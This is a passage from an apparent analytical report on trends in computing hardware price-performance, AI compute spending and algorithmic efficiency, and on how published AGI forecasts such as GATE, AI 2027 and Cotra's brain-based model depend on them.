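| 1999 | Paul Packan of Intel warned that the industry had no known solutions to problems with transistors below about 100 nm. | Chip makers went well below 100 nm, but clock speeds stalled within about five years. |
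| 2007 | Gordon Moore expected a fundamental limit in 10 to 15 years. | Density was still rising in 2025, but much more slowly. |
| 2010 | Bill Dally of Nvidia wrote that the growth in CPU performance associated with Moore's law was dead. | Single-core performance kept rising, at a small fraction of its old rate. |
| 2013 | Robert Colwell of DARPA, a US defence research agency, expected the end around 2020 to 2022, at 7 or 5 nm. | TSMC moved on to 3 nm and 2 nm processes, with smaller gains from each. |

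Taken literally, every prediction that shrinking would end has been wrong, as was the 2016 expectation that 3D NAND might stop at around 300 layers. But several of the warnings came shortly before a real slowdown. Engineers usually identified a genuine obstacle but underestimated how many ways there were around it. The people extending trends didn't expect progress to slow as much as it did when those workarounds were used.

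A ten-year forecast should therefore give more weight to a gradual slowdown than to a sudden stop or an unchanged rate. The large error in clock-speed forecasts also shows that forecasting a single measure is risky. Performance per dollar has been more reliable to forecast because designers can improve it in several ways.

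## What AI forecasts do with the hardware trend

AI forecasts usually represent hardware progress as a yearly growth rate in operations per dollar, sometimes with a ceiling. The forecaster combines this rate with assumptions about spending and algorithms, then estimates when developers will have enough computation to reach some milestone. Most published forecasts use hardware rates between about 27% and 35% a year. The dates they predict differ by decades, mainly because their other assumptions differ.

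### Forecasts based on the human brain

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system comparable to the human brain, and when a developer could afford it. Cotra assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would double about every 2.5 years. Cotra's median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

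The rate of hardware improvement makes a large difference over 30 years. Doubling every 2.5 years gives about a 4,000-fold gain by 2050. Growth of 49% a year, Epoch AI's recent estimate, would give about 157,000-fold, while doubling every five years would give only 64-fold.

Cotra's hardware assumption has held up well. It nearly matches the doubling time of 2.46 years that Epoch AI measured in 2022, and later studies found slightly faster growth. Total computation was harder to predict. Tom Davidson extended Cotra's method to include AI speeding up its own development, and originally predicted that AI able to do almost everything people can, called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would arrive in 2040. Computation and algorithms both progressed faster than Davidson had assumed, and with updated figures the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Price-performance growth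 did not speed up nearly enough to explain the extra computation, so much of it must have come from higher spending.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of ten necessary steps and got 0.4%. The least likely step, at 16%, was that AI could do a person's work for less than $25 an hour. They estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by about 27% a year, which is somewhat under 40-fold in 15 years, and put the upper limit at about 100-fold.

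At the H100 cost calculated earlier, 64 cents per quintillion useful operations, 10²⁰ FLOP/s costs about $230,000 an hour, which shows how much the hardware rate matters here.

| Hardware growth per year | Gain in 15 years | Cost per hour of 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Further reduction needed to reach $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 36-fold | $6,400 | 256-fold |
| 36% | 100-fold | $2,300 | 92-fold |
| 49% | 400-fold | $580 | 23-fold |

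The fastest rate of hardware progress leaves a gap about a tenth as large as the slowest does. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only 80% odds that AGI would need between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times as much computation as the brain. Their result therefore depends much more on this brain-based estimate than on the hardware trend.

Since 2023, AI companies have got more computation per dollar than a 27% rate implies, although the gap is small if 4-bit arithmetic is excluded. The brain estimate of 10²⁰ FLOP/s looks weaker. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to generate 100 tokens per second, one five-millionth of that estimate, and models of roughly this kind already complete software tasks that take skilled people hours. AGI may need far more computation than these models, but the brain is a poor guide to how much computation useful work requires.

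### GATE and its ceiling

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how AI development and the economy affect each other. It starts from the price-performance of an H100, roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar, and caps it at 10²³, which is 100,000 times higher. Chips that cheap would cost more to power than to buy, even at the energy-efficiency limit for conventional chips.

Hardware growth in GATE slows as it approaches the ceiling:

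growth rate = underlying rate × (log ceiling − log current level) / (log ceiling − log starting level)

After a tenfold gain, hardware has four of the five factors of ten left, so it grows at 80% of its underlying rate. The table uses an assumed underlying rate of 33% a year. In GATE itself, this rate also depends on how much companies invest in research.

| Years | Gain without a ceiling | Gain with GATE's ceiling |
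|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17-fold | 12-fold |
| 20 | 300-fold | 90-fold |
| 30 | 5,200-fold | 420-fold |

For a ten-year forecast, the ceiling matters much less than the ordinary uncertainty in hardware trends. With its median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034, too early for the ceiling to have much effect. Recent data can't test the ceiling, because the best Nvidia chip in Epoch AI's price data has only 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and at that level GATE's growth rate has fallen by just 7%.

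The model's cost of rapid expansion may matter sooner. If Q is the existing stock of computing power and x is the fraction a buyer adds in a year, GATE's formula can be written as

cost = (Q / (χ × a × H)) × ((a × x + 1)^χ − 1)

where H is the computing power a dollar buys, and χ and a set how quickly shortages raise costs. With illustrative values of χ = 2 and a = 1, adding 10% to the stock costs 5% more than the normal price, while doubling it costs 50% more. GATE uses values of χ above 2, which makes rapid growth even more expensive.

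GPU rental prices in 2026 support this part of the model. Hourly prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year as AI companies competed for a limited supply, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A forecast based only on the trend in chip price-performance would have missed this increase.

### The AI 2027 forecast and its successors

*AI 2027*, a scenario about very rapid AI progress published in April 2025, takes its hardware assumptions from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with chip efficiency contributing a factor of 1.35 and chip production a factor of 1.65. The leading AI company's share of that stock would grow 1.5-fold a year, so its own computing power would grow about 3.4-fold a year.

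In Dean's forecast, efficiency means speed per unit of chip area, not per dollar. But Dean also expected the full cost of owning the equivalent of one H100 to fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027, which implies price-performance growth of 35% a year.

So far, growth has been faster than Dean expected.

| | Dean's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the world, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million |
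| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1-fold | About threefold |
| Spending on AI datacentres, 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |

Dean also correctly forecast that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit production. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that they did in 2025.

Dean expected that after 2027 a shortage of wafers would cut growth in chip production from 1.65-fold a year to about 1.25-fold. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on Dean's work, projects that total AI computing power will be growing only 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of the limited supply of EUV machines, which print the finest circuits.

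The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replaced its forecasting model in December 2025. With median settings, the new model put a "superhuman coder" in December 2031, about five years later than the old one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about one of those years to slower growth in the leading company's computation and workforce, and another to accounting for the computation researchers need for experiments. The largest change, about two years, came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrives.

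The group's dates have since moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 for a related milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A later update from the group made the dates slightly earlier still. Neither revision looks like an effect of the hardware trend, which moves slowly and can hardly shift a forecast by more than a year in a few months.

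### How much growth comes from spending

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing by growth of 1.49-fold in performance per dollar leaves

2.5 / 1.49 ≈ 1.7

for growth in spending. Measured in doublings, hardware accounts for about 44% of the growth and spending for the other 56%.

However, the first rate covers 2024 to mid-2026, while the second covers 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI also measures capacity in 8-bit operations, but its price-performance estimate partly counts the extra speed of 4-bit arithmetic. If price-performance grew 30% a year, a figure that excludes most of that extra speed, spending would have to grow 1.9-fold a year and would account for over 70% of the doublings.

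Company accounts fit the lower estimate of spending growth better. Epoch AI found from financial filings that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown about 70% a year. That figure includes buildings and other equipment as well as chips, so it is only a rough check.

The largest AI clusters have grown at about the same pace, for partly different reasons. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that their speed rose about 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold. The growth in speed per chip overstates how much cheaper hardware contributed, because newer chips also cost more.

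Leading AI developers can increase their computing power faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, because its datacentres' electrical capacity tripled each year and its chips became more efficient. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. They would then use about 80% of the total within five years, so they could not keep increasing their share for long.

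The next table shows what would happen to the world's stock of AI computing power if spending levelled off. It assumes that the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year and that nobody retires old chips.

| Annual spending | Price-performance growth | Stock after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 68% a year | 49% a year | 98-fold |
| Grows 68% a year | None | 19-fold |
| Flat | 49% a year | 13-fold |
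| Flat | 33% a year | 9-fold |
| Flat | None | 4-fold |

The stock keeps growing even in the last row because buyers add as many chips each year as they did in the year before spending levelled off. But growth would slow quickly. With flat spending and 33% growth in price-performance, the stock would grow 80% in the first year and 41% in the fifth, then keep slowing towards 33%. The stock would fall further behind the old trend if companies retired chips at GATE's rate of about 30% a year.

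### How long spending can keep growing

Operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, has grown only about 23% a year at the five large cloud companies. Their combined capital spending would exceed it from around the third quarter of 2026 on Epoch AI's trend lines, though the date moves by a quarter or so depending on which years the trend includes. Oracle's spending already exceeded its operating cash flow, Amazon's was close to doing so, and Microsoft's would not until 2028.

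The companies' combined capital spending seems to have overtaken their operating cash flow slightly early. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that this began in the second quarter. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had already fallen to $1.2 billion for the 12 months to March, from about $26 billion a year earlier.

These companies are still very profitable, so they can borrow, sell shares or spend their savings. Analysts have also kept raising their average estimate of AI capital spending in 2026, from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. But spending can't keep growing at 70% a year for long. At that rate, $1 trillion in 2027 would become almost $5 trillion in 2030 and $14 trillion in 2032, about 14% of today's world output.

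Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a company can buy up to $1 billion of GPUs in about half a year, while a datacentre costing $10 billion or more takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, a developer might need a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. If investors wait for results from one project before paying for a larger one, these delays slow growth even when money is available.

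Epoch AI's *AI 2030* argues that current trends in computation, investment and energy can probably continue until 2030, unless investors lose confidence or governments tighten regulation. A few years ago, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that growth in AI's use of computation could not last long and that a slowdown might already have begun, but developers have since kept increasing training computation about fivefold a year.

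CSET's warning was too early, but spending now takes up much more of what companies and the economy can afford. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer gain share, growing their computation fourfold a year would require capital spending to more than double every year. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A forecast that runs past 2030 should therefore include slower spending growth unless it also predicts an economic boom.

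### Hardware and algorithms

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than the price of an operation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined the prices companies charged for language models between April 2024 and November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell five- to tenfold a year. A smaller sample of programming results gave a similar but less certain rate.

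Part of this fall came from competition. To exclude most of it, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can run these models, so prices should stay close to costs. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left about a threefold improvement a year. They attribute this to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and smaller models that imitate larger ones.

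If hardware price-performance grows about 30% a year, algorithms have provided roughly four times as many doublings as hardware. Without any hardware improvement, a price that fell fivefold each year would still have fallen almost fourfold.

The study covers only 19 months, and the rate at which prices fell varied widely. On one science test, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of 1.7. When Gundlach's group included models that were not the best value at the time, prices fell about half as fast.

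The most capable models have also become more expensive to use. The cost of running them on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and generated more text while reasoning. About half of the progress on the science test was associated with higher spending per answer. Better algorithms therefore quickly lower the cost of existing abilities, but developers still need more computation to reach new ones.

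Even the algorithmic gains may depend on hardware. Researchers have to test new ideas by training models, and a company with more chips can test more ideas or test them at a larger scale. If computing power grows more slowly, algorithms may improve more slowly too.

### What a slowdown would do to AI capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated this effect using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR defines an AI system's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the system succeeds at 50% of the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

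Their model has two parts. Time horizon grows with training computation and with algorithmic efficiency, and algorithmic efficiency grows with the computation used for experiments. In logarithmic growth rates,

growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training computation + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

growth in algorithmic efficiency ≈ 0.95 × growth in experimental computation

The first coefficient comes from two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of computation, so comparing them isolates the effect of computation. The second coefficient comes from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. If both kinds of computation grow half as fast, time horizon also grows half as fast.

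Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's spending plans, under which growth in computation slows from about 2028, and assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. They projected that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown starts.

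The evidence for the model is limited. A single slope fits the 30 data points well, but the gains from computation seem to level off slightly for the largest AI models. When Whitfill's group allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. Allowing for growth in the number of researchers made little difference, as halving the growth of computation still slowed time horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% before.

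The same coefficients can show the effect of slower hardware progress alone. They imply that computation grew about 3.8-fold a year if the time horizon doubled every seven months. If price-performance grew 33% a year, spending grew about 2.9-fold. The table gives the time horizon's long-run doubling time under different assumptions. The last column assumes that algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year, the rate Whitfill and colleagues estimated, regardless of how much computation researchers have.

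| Growth in spending | Growth in price-performance | Doubling time if algorithms depend on computation | Doubling time if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9-fold a year | 33% | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2.9-fold a year | None | 9 months | 8 months |
| 1.7-fold a year | 33% | 12 months | 9 months |
| None | 33% | 33 months | 12 months |
| None | 15% | 67 months | 13 months |
| None | None | Growth fades out | 14 months |

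While spending grows quickly, even a complete stop in hardware progress lengthens the doubling time by only about two months. Once spending is flat, the rate of hardware progress can matter a great deal. If algorithmic progress depends on computation, slowing price-performance growth from 33% to 15% lengthens the doubling time from less than three years to more than five. If it doesn't, the same slowdown adds about a month.

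The main disagreement is therefore about algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of computation, not of researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out AI systems improving AI software ever faster on a fixed number of chips. The AI Futures Project's model allows for this, and software provides most of the progress towards AGI in most of its simulations. But with median settings, better research judgement alone doesn't produce ever faster progress; each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last.

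The seven-month starting rate may also be too slow. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* mentions a more recent doubling time of about four months. One of its forecasters suspects that this faster pace is temporary, because companies have been rapidly increasing the share of computation they use for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and can't raise that share forever. If so, the seven-month rate is reasonable for long forecasts but will underestimate progress over the next year or two.

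### Can AI speed up chip design?

AI could raise the hardware growth rate by doing some of the research behind new chips. GATE represents hardware research with

growth rate = θ × H^(−φ) × (research investment)^λ

where H is the current price-performance, φ describes how much harder progress becomes as hardware improves, and λ describes the returns to extra research. The constant θ sets the overall pace. If AI doubled the effective amount of research and λ were 1, growth would double at first. If λ were 0.5, it would rise by only 41%. In either case, growth would then slow again as the remaining improvements became harder to find.

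Dean expected automated chip design to have only a small effect by 2027, raising the average chip's efficiency to 2.4 times that of an H100 instead of 2.2 times. At the ordinary rate of progress, 35% a year, that gain would take between three and four months. Most of the gain would come from chips specialised for running finished models. Dean thought AI companies would mostly use automated researchers for software, where they can test results much sooner.

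The evidence from 2026 is indirect, but it doesn't show hardware progress speeding up. Epoch AI sees weak signs that growth in new computing capacity has slowed further since 2024, although these may reflect the gap before Nvidia's Rubin chips reach customers in large numbers. Better processor designs can't remove the shortages of memory and packaging that limited production in 2025. A design that needed less silicon would save little money, because silicon is a small part of an AI chip's cost.

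A design that did more operations with the same silicon and memory would help more, as tensor cores did. But the company would still have to manufacture and test it, and customers would have to replace their old chips. The AI Futures Project leaves automated hardware research out of its model, but one of its forecasters thinks that once AI can do nearly all AI research, it might make a substantial difference to hardware within a year.

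Software for existing chips could improve sooner. In GATE, better hardware affects only new purchases, while better software raises the output of every installed chip. AI systems that are good at programming could do more of the tuning that Nvidia's engineers did for the H100, without waiting for a factory to make new chips. This would raise utilisation without changing the chips' price-performance.
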